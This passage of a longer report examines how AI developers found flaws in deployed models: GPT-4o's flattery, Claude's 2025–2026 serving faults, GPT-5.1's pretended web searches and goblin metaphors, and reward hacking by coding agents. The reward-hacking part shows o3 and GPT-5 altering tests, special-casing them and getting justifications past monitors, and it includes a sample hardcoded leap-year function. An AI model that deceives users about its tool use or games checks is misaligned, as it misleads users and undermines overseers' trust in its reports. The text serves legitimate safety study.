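None of these experiments measured psychosis or suicide, and researchers could not ethically set out to cause either. The results show that sycophantic replies can change ordinary people's judgment, usually by a modest amount, but not how often such replies push someone into a crisis. OpenAI could learn more from its A/B tests by comparing how many people in each group later show signs of crisis. The improvements it published in October 2025 concern the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read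 them.

A court hearing a lawsuit over whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death will have the chat history and other evidence about that person's life. It does not need to know how often chatbots cause harm, and population averages will be of limited help in showing that ChatGPT did or did not contribute.

### Why the harm took so long to notice

Delusion and dependence build up over many messages. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* describes a simulated user who weighs evidence perfectly rationally but can still spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

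An invented example shows the basic mechanism. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial gives an idea a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. The user assumes that a supportive reply is twice as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong, so each one doubles the odds. After ten such replies the odds are 1,024 to 99, a 91% chance. But if the chatbot would have supported the idea either way, its replies contained no information about whether the idea is right, and the user should still give it a 1% chance.

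*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with people. Participants trying to discover a hidden rule became more confident after talking to a popular chatbot with its default behavior, but came no closer to finding the rule.

A test that scores one reply at a time can miss this, because each reply may seem merely encouraging. OpenAI has since written that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. OpenAI says it has also developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Even these will probably miss effects that develop over weeks. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt more understood with each session, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones.

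Users also like the replies that harm them. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. The April update had also done better on user ratings and return visits.

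People had complained about the crude flattery of the April update, but users who believe the flattery have little reason to complain. Relatives may be the first to notice the problem, and they may learn what the chatbot wrote only after a crisis, as Adam Raine's parents did when they searched his phone.

Finally, the people in most serious trouble are a tiny share of users. If 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a random group of 10,000 users contains about seven of them. Their experience would barely change an average rating, even though 0.07% of all ChatGPT users is hundreds of thousands of people.

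### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI said these users wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By October, OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models, which gave GPT-4o's remaining users some protection.

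On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 291 days after the April rollback had begun. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though that is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The company cited this low use and the improvements in newer models, and did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model remained available through the API, so developers could continue to build on it.

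Published measurements of sycophancy lag behind new models. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers released the first version of these results in October 2025, so the results cover no models from 2026.

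Newer evidence from real use is less specific. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic analysis of conversations with Claude, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and that users sometimes pressed the model for validation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives no sycophancy score.

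## The Claude quality drops of 2025 and 2026: weeks of complaints before a cause was found

Many people who used GPT-4o liked the replies that harmed them, so they had little reason to complain. When Anthropic's Claude got worse in August 2025, and again in March 2026, users did complain, but the company still needed weeks to work out what was wrong. Three faults caused the first drop, three changes to Claude Code caused the second, and none of the six involved the model's weights.

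| Fault or change | Where users met it | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 or 18 days |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
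| Discarded reasoning | Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Length limit in the system prompt | Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

### Complaints with no known cause

Users had already accused Anthropic of letting Claude get worse in 2024. In April, they said that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August, users complained about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Alex Albert answered that an investigation did not show "any widespread issues" and that the company had changed neither the model nor the software that served it.

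Those complaints may have been false alarms. A language model's output is partly random, so among millions of users some will get a run of bad answers on any given day. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it. But Anthropic's replies didn't rule out a real fault, because a search for widespread problems can miss one that affects 1% of requests.

Such a fault can be hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 5% of replies, and a fault raises this to 10% for the replies it affects. If it affects 0.8% of replies, the overall rate rises to 5.04%, which nobody will notice if the rate usually varies by a few tenths of a point from day to day. If it affects 16% of replies, the overall rate rises to 5.8%, and the company has a chance of noticing. In August 2025, the share of replies affected by one of Anthropic's faults grew from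 0.8% to 16%.

### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic described the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published on 17 September. The earliest began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to Sonnet 4 started going by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or word fragments) at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across machines, which misdirected more requests. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

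The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. One person could have a bad session from start to finish while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was rare on the cloud platforms that resell Claude. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

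The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and some code contained syntax errors.

The third fault affected the step that picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability. The software then keeps enough of the most likely tokens to cover about 99% of the total probability and draws one at random. Sorting every token by probability is slow when a model runs across dozens of chips, so on TPUs Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Engineers expected this method to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a machine handles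 together), it dropped the most likely token.

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. If the software drops "Paris", it must draw from candidates that share the remaining 3%, so the user gets a wrong answer even though the model ranked the right one first.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. They attributed this to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits, so two operations could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. This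 exposed the fault in the approximate method, which the workaround had also been masking.

The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automated checks on individual pieces of code. He noted that the code Anthropic published to demonstrate the bug printed results without checking them. A unit test for the approximate method would have taken little effort, but it would have caught the bug only if it happened to use one of the affected batch sizes.

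### From the first admission to the cause

Anthropic first admitted a drop in quality on 29 August, according to IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the company's status notice. The notice covered 56.5 hours from 25 to 28 August, when Opus 4.1 gave some users worse answers. Anthropic attributed this to an update to its serving software, which it had already rolled back for that model. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) called the notice notable because complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded.

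The dates in the notice match those in the postmortem for corrupted output on the Opus models. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the fault and reversed the change there too. When Anthropic published the notice, it had recognized and partly fixed this fault, but the misrouting, which was a larger one, got worse that same day.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, so the discovery gap for that fault was at most 30 days. During the first 24 days, the fault affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests. The fix did not reach every platform until 18 September, the day after Anthropic closed the incident.

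Some complaints from those weeks still have no explanation. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a 9 September post on the personal blog I Like Kill Nerds, a user wrote that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1 that day, but the postmortem lists no fault in that model after 28 August. The blogger may have encountered the known fault in August, a later one that Anthropic never found, or the model's ordinary limits. A company reading thousands of such reports faces the same uncertainty with each one.

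### Why the tests and reports did not help sooner

Before changing its serving software, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases the change to a small group first. These checks missed the decline in 2025, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company. A coding benchmark, for example, usually records whether the finished program works. If a stray character breaks the code and Claude fixes it two steps later, the user sees the error, but the benchmark run is still scored as a success.

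The complaints could have made up for the weak tests if engineers had been able to read the conversations behind them. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they can, especially if users haven't submitted the conversations as feedback. According to the postmortem passage that Willison quotes, this protected users but kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Looser rules would have sped up the search but reduced privacy for everyone whose conversations were fine. A button that lets users submit a bad exchange avoids most of that conflict, but it only works if they recognize a bad answer and bother to report it.

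The reports contradicted one another. One user saw foreign characters, another had a confused session, and a third, on a different cloud, saw nothing wrong. Anthropic also had no good way to match complaints to recent changes in its systems. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's change to traffic distribution, which had seemed routine.

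### Three changes to Claude Code

The second episode began on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, a trade-off it announced openly. Some users had complained that at the high setting the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. When others objected to the medium setting, Anthropic first made the choice more prominent, with a startup notice and an on-screen selector. Most people still stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the old default. Anthropic did not have to search for a cause because it knew from the start what it had changed.

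Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is therefore true of the weights but less reassuring about the product. The company told Fortune (2026) that computing power was a constraint across the industry, but that the problems in Claude Code had "specific technical causes". That fairly describes two of the three changes, but the first was a judgment about what users would accept.

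The change of 26 March contained a hidden bug, which kept clearing Claude's old reasoning. Claude Code normally leaves that reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches the processed conversation for a while to avoid processing it again. Once a session has been idle for over an hour, the cache has expired and the system must reprocess the whole conversation. Deleting the old reasoning once at that point would have left less to process.

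Because the deletion stayed on, the software kept only the latest block of reasoning with each new request. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and it made odd tool choices.

Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the system had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, a complaint that had seemed unrelated to the forgetfulness caused by the same bug.

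The third change, on 16 April, was the length limit in the system prompt. It allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 for final answers, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. Engineers later found the 3% drop by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and measuring the effect.

A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, luck will typically move its score by about two percentage points from one run to the next. Anyone who runs many evaluations should expect one of them to dip by chance. But Anthropic saw the same drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Removing one line of text also took almost no effort.

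InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the effects varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Users who had manually chosen high effort avoided the first problem, and those who never left a session idle for an hour avoided the second. These were the only two problems that overlapped, and they did so for twelve days. None of the three was active from 10 to 16 April, so a user who tested the tool that week could have correctly concluded that it was fine.

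The changes affected developers who had built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, but not those who used the API.

### Why the safeguards of 2025 did not catch the faults of 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and to run them continuously on its production servers. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and began building tools to investigate users' reports without compromising their privacy.

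Those measures may well have worked in the layer they covered. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API and the serving software beneath it were working properly. The new faults were one layer higher, in Claude Code, where a request could lose half its history before it reached the server.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, within days of the first change, and again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. An automated test that runs a task from start to finish never pauses for an hour, so it could not trigger the memory bug.

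Many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features rather than the public version. An internal-only experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It has promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will also go out gradually, after a waiting period. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, since they did catch it four days later. They would not have stopped the change in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had already measured the resulting loss of intelligence in its tests and accepted it.

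The company also asked Claude to review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose code it knew to be faulty and did not report how often the same reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. False alarms matter because engineers will soon stop reading the warnings if every change triggers a false one.

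Anthropic gave the most credit to users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted reproducible examples. It wrote that these users "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

### Whether these were flaws of the model

These problems were largely ordinary software trouble, with limited bearing on flaws in a model's character. A routing mistake and a setting that fails to switch off are familiar errors, and Anthropic fixed them without retraining anything. Willison wrote that the complaints of 2026 were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame. Claude was not disposed to write Thai characters the way GPT-4o was disposed to flatter.

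The objection is weaker for the length limit. The software worked as designed and Claude followed the instruction to be brief, but the brevity made its work worse. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. An engineer could not have learned the effect of a 25-word limit by reading the code, because the effect depended on the model.

Serving faults are easier to diagnose than learned flaws because engineers can send the same prompts to the same weights on a healthy server and compare the replies. Flattery learned in training has no correct version to compare against, so somebody has to decide what a good reply would have been. But serving faults are harder to reproduce. Anyone could reproduce GPT-4o's flattery over a weekend, whereas Claude's faults depended on the server, the session and the date. The weeks Anthropic took are therefore a poor estimate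 of how long a company would need to find a learned flaw.

The episodes are better evidence about how a company handles complaints, because nobody knows which kind of flaw is involved when a complaint arrives. Either kind will last longer if the person who reads the complaint attributes it to normal variation.

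## Two training errors in GPT-5.1: goblin metaphors and pretended web searches

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025, learned two flaws in training from rewards that favored the wrong behavior, whereas the faults behind Claude's quality drops lay outside the model's weights. GPT-5.1 put goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, and it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Within weeks of the release, OpenAI had counted the goblin mentions, but it took months to find their cause. The pretended searches were far too common and almost impossible for users to see.

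### The first count

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began when users complained after the launch that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

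A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI did not publish the original rate. In a hypothetical case where one reply in 100,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 100,000 would have afterward, and most users would never have seen one. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming. It thinks the behavior may have started before GPT-5.1.

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the passage needs. Identifying one takes repeated observations, because a single "little goblin" in an answer about a software bug is only a figure of speech. Each user saw only their own conversations, while OpenAI could count words across all of ChatGPT. But OpenAI's usual checks did not detect the goblin habit, because it didn't lower any test score or disturb any training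 metric.

### From a personality setting to a reward

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and its staff and users noticed a much bigger increase in mentions of creatures. A second analysis found that these mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a reply elsewhere in ChatGPT.

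Choosing the personality added a system prompt instructing the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This prompt explained part of the pattern, but a third of the mentions came from replies written without it, so there had to be another cause.

OpenAI then examined answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

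That comparison doesn't show whether the reward favored goblins themselves or playfulness in general, since answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways too. Researchers could separate the two by replacing only the word "goblin" in an answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI does not report doing so. The distinction hardly matters for fixing the model, because training makes goblins more common in either case.

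The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which didn't explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary replies. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions with the prompt tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 replies, mentions without it might have tripled from 1 to 3. The same weights produce both kinds of reply, so training that changes one can also change the other.

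### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

Developers often train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, which can amplify a small preference. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favors a playful style and some of the playful answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often as training goes on. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further.

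Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers mentions a goblin, and the reward makes such answers three times as likely to be selected as training examples for the next round. About 3 in 1,000 of those examples then mention a goblin. If the model copies that rate and the selection works the same way again, the rate rises to about 9 in 1,000 in the next round and 27 in 1,000 in the one after. Real training data comes from many sources, which slows the growth, but the rate still rises even if nobody intends it to.

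When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found other creatures that nobody had been counting, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The November check had covered only the two words that one researcher happened to notice, so it couldn't detect the other creatures.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The reused examples may explain the increase, as may the reward itself if it was still in place for part of the training. OpenAI's account does not separate the two effects, which would have required training another version of the model on cleaned data.

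OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Those two measures affect only future training, so they could not undo what GPT-5.5 had already learned. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid them. As with the flattery of April 2025, the instruction restrained the behavior without changing the model's weights.

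A developer that trains one model while selling another can therefore understand a flaw and still release a new model that has it. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, about five months after the first count. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether later models still have the habit. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models.

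### Noticed in November, explained in spring

OpenAI measured the goblin metaphors in November 2025 but did not yet regard them as a problem that needed solving. The better discovery date is therefore March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, which makes the discovery gap about four months. Using the November date would make it less than three weeks.

OpenAI traced the goblin metaphors to their cause in two steps. It first linked them to the Nerdy personality, and says only that this happened after GPT-5.4 came out. It then found the reward signal responsible, no later than 29 April, when it published its explanation.

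If someone had broken down the November count by personality, which would have taken little work, they might have found the link then, perhaps early enough to keep the problem out of GPT-5.5. That step looks obvious only in hindsight. Thousands of words must become more or less common whenever a company changes its model, most of those changes mean nothing, and OpenAI had no particular reason to investigate this one.

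### Searches that never happened

The second flaw involved the browser tool, which lets a ChatGPT model search the web and open pages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI use the term "calculator hacking" for when a model uses this tool to calculate but behaves as though it had done a search. They date the behavior to GPT-5.1.

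In a hypothetical case, a user asks what a salary of $62,500 would come to after a typical raise. The model sends the calculation 62,500 × 1.04 to the browser tool, gets back 65,000, and answers as if it had looked up typical raises. The arithmetic is right, but the 4% had no source, and the user has reason to think it came from the web.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies the pretended web searches as reward hacking, which implies that training caused them. Neither that post nor the paper describes the faulty reward. One clue is the name OpenAI gave the behavior in its GPT-5.4 system card, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". An answer based on a real search should cite the pages it used, but a calculation has no pages to cite.

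Suppose training gives 0.2 points for using the browser and takes away 0.1 for a citation that doesn't support the answer. A real search that ends in one weak citation earns 0.1, and answering without the browser earns nothing. Using the browser to do a pointless sum earns 0.2, because there is no citation to penalize. Training would then make pointless sums more common. The actual reward may have worked differently, but any reward for using a tool could cause the same problem if it doesn't check what the tool was used for.

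### How much of GPT-5.1's deception it explains

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's actions or internal reasoning. This includes invented facts, false reports about tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025) compares GPT-5.1 with its successor in real traffic and on several tests built to provoke deception.

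| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions that need browsing, with the browser broken | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 34.1% | 54.0% |

In real traffic, about one GPT-5.1 reply in 13 was deceptive, nearly five times the rate for GPT-5.2. The artificial tests in the last three rows do not show this difference. GPT-5.1 did about as well as GPT-5.2 with a broken browser and better on the other two tests. The browser test is the most telling because it seems to be aimed at this sort of dishonesty. But it measures what a model does when browsing fails, and calculator hacking requires a working browser.

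The system card does not divide the 7.7% among the kinds of deception, but the models released before and after GPT-5.1 allow a rough estimate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both had deception rates close to 1.6%, with GPT-5's slightly higher. If the kinds of deception found in those models were about as common in GPT-5.1, the remaining 6.1 points, about four-fifths of the total, came from something peculiar to GPT-5.1, most likely calculator hacking. That was the only new kind of misaligned behavior OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior measured in GPT-5.1.

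The estimate makes the strong assumption that nothing else about GPT-5.1's honesty changed. The figures in Williams and colleagues give a firmer lower limit. The most common misbehavior they list for GPT-5.4, stating invented facts, appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common, so it affected at least one reply in about 310.

### When and how OpenAI found it

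OpenAI knew by 11 December, 29 days after the release, that GPT-5.1 was deceiving users unusually often. It is less clear when OpenAI identified calculator hacking in particular. Williams and colleagues took their categories of misalignment, slightly refined, from a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. If that post already included calculator hacking, OpenAI found the behavior within seven weeks of the release. OpenAI had recognized it by 5 March 2026 at the latest, when the *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) listed it as a known behavior of GPT-5.1.

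None of these accounts mentions a complaint from a user. The figures come from automated review, in which a second model reads a conversation and judges the last reply. To decide whether the reply was deceptive, it also reads the private reasoning preceding the reply. For the 2026 paper, OpenAI reviewed about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations from 12 November to 9 December. Williams and colleagues found that a similar audit could have revealed the behavior before release.

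This kind of review depends on the model's reasoning being readable and honest. If a model plans and does a sum in its reasoning, then writes as though it had searched, the reviewing model can see the contradiction. If the model had also learned to call the sum a search in its reasoning, the reviewing model would have had less evidence, though it could still have checked the browser call. Reviewing models also miss some cases and wrongly flag others, so the measured rates are inexact.

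Calculator hacking became much rarer in GPT-5.2, at 11.0 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Given the sample sizes, these rates correspond to roughly 22 and 250 replies, so the threefold rise is too large to attribute to chance. Williams and colleagues do not say whether the later models inherited the behavior through reused training data, as GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin metaphors, or learned it again from a reward that still allowed it.

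### A public joke and a private finding

The goblins became famous because OpenAI tried to suppress them. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, and the code included the instructions for GPT-5.5. One instruction was to "never talk about goblins" or a list of other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* called the policy weirdly emphatic. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, noted that the ban appears twice in about 3,500 words of otherwise mostly dull guidance. OpenAI's explanation included a command for running Codex without the ban.

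When the model engaged in calculator hacking, users saw nothing funny or even unusual. They got a fluent answer, often with arithmetic they could check and find correct. Only the record of what the model had sent to the browser would have revealed the behavior, and few people read such records.

OpenAI cut calculator hacking to a small fraction of its former rate within a month, but the goblin metaphors, which everyone could see, kept becoming more common through two more models. The system card's discussion of deception gives no reason for the drop in calculator hacking, so it may have been partly luck. More likely, OpenAI fixed it sooner because it already measured deception in its traffic and treated it as a safety matter, whereas it had no standing measure of odd metaphors and little reason to hurry.

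OpenAI designed its automated review to detect misalignment, and the review missed the goblin metaphors because the reviewing model would not have classified them as misaligned. The GPT-5.1 conversations in the 2026 paper date from the weeks when goblin mentions had nearly tripled, but the audit reported only one new behavior, calculator hacking. The sample also excluded business accounts, Codex and all API traffic, so how often GPT-5.1 pretended to search in other companies' products is unknown.

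## Reward hacking in coding agents: a known flaw that returns in new forms

Calculator hacking was new to OpenAI, but reward hacking is much older than GPT-5.1. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that was supposed to complete a virtual boat race but drove in circles collecting powerups. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and edit software with little supervision, have the same weakness. Their developers know about it and often disclose it at release, but they can still miss the particular form it takes in a new model.

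### How automatic tests can teach a model to cheat

Programming suits reinforcement learning because a computer can do the grading. The developer gives the model a task, runs the code it writes against a set of tests, and rewards it if the tests pass.

Suppose the task is to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 2023, 2024 and 1900. Leap years are divisible by 4, but a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. A model that forgets the exception fails the third test. It can then correct the rule, or it can write this:

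```
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The code passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Programmers call this special-casing. It earns the same reward as a correct solution, so training makes both more likely.

The problem is worse on hard tasks. If a model solves a task properly in 10 of 100 attempts and passes by special-casing the tests in 5, a third of the rewarded attempts are hacks. If the model can't solve the task at all, every rewarded attempt is a hack.

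Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, learns to favor its instructions or the grading software when the two conflict. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training went on.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3: known before release

Anthropic noted special-casing in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It had therefore recognized the flaw before the release, making the discovery gap zero, but the released model still had the flaw.

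METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught o3 reward hacking in tests before the model's release in April 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), published in June, describes o3 changing tests or scoring code, or obtaining an answer that the scoring software used to check its work. An early version did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suspects that cheating was easier on RE-Bench because o3 could see the entire scoring function, but the tasks may also have been harder.

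METR found the hacks in two ways. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Checking scores doesn't work on HCAST, where scores have a ceiling, so a monitoring model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious ones for people to review. To compare the methods, METR tried both on runs of an older Claude model. Both found the same two hacks, the monitoring model found two more, and the score check found one more.

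That makes five hacks. The score check found three and the monitor found four, including two found by both. If the methods miss hacks independently, a standard estimate of the true total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, which suggests that both missed about one. This estimate rests on very few hacks, and it may be too low because a subtle hack would probably evade both methods. METR warned that it may have significantly undercounted.

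o3 seemed to understand what users wanted. When METR asked it whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. Telling it not to hack barely helped. In results that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to hack one task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs and could be chance.

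### Tasks with no honest solution

METR's tasks had honest solutions, so somebody had to judge whether a high score was a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. The researchers took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function is supposed to double a number, for instance, a changed test might require it to turn 2 into 5. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and report any faulty test. An honest model should score zero, so any pass is a hack.

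The impossible tasks based on SWE-bench involve real software with many files. GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed expected result and 54% of those with an added test that contradicted an existing one. On short puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench with one changed expected result, it passed only 2.9%. These rates don't estimate how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, where tests usually agree with the instructions.

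The wording of the prompt mattered much more than METR had found with o3. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. This may be because the prompt gave the model an honest alternative, telling it to stop and explain the problem, whereas METR's had mostly told it what not to do. On the larger tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with a strict prompt, but this fell to 9% when it could formally hand the task back to a person. Claude Opus 4.1 used that option much less than GPT-5 did.

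Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to identify cheating in transcripts. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger tasks. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted its task and justified it as "backward compatibility", an ordinary reason to keep old behavior in software, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

The developers already knew about the flaw. In the August 2025 system card for Opus 4.1, Anthropic had reported its own tests with impossible tasks.

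### New forms in 2026

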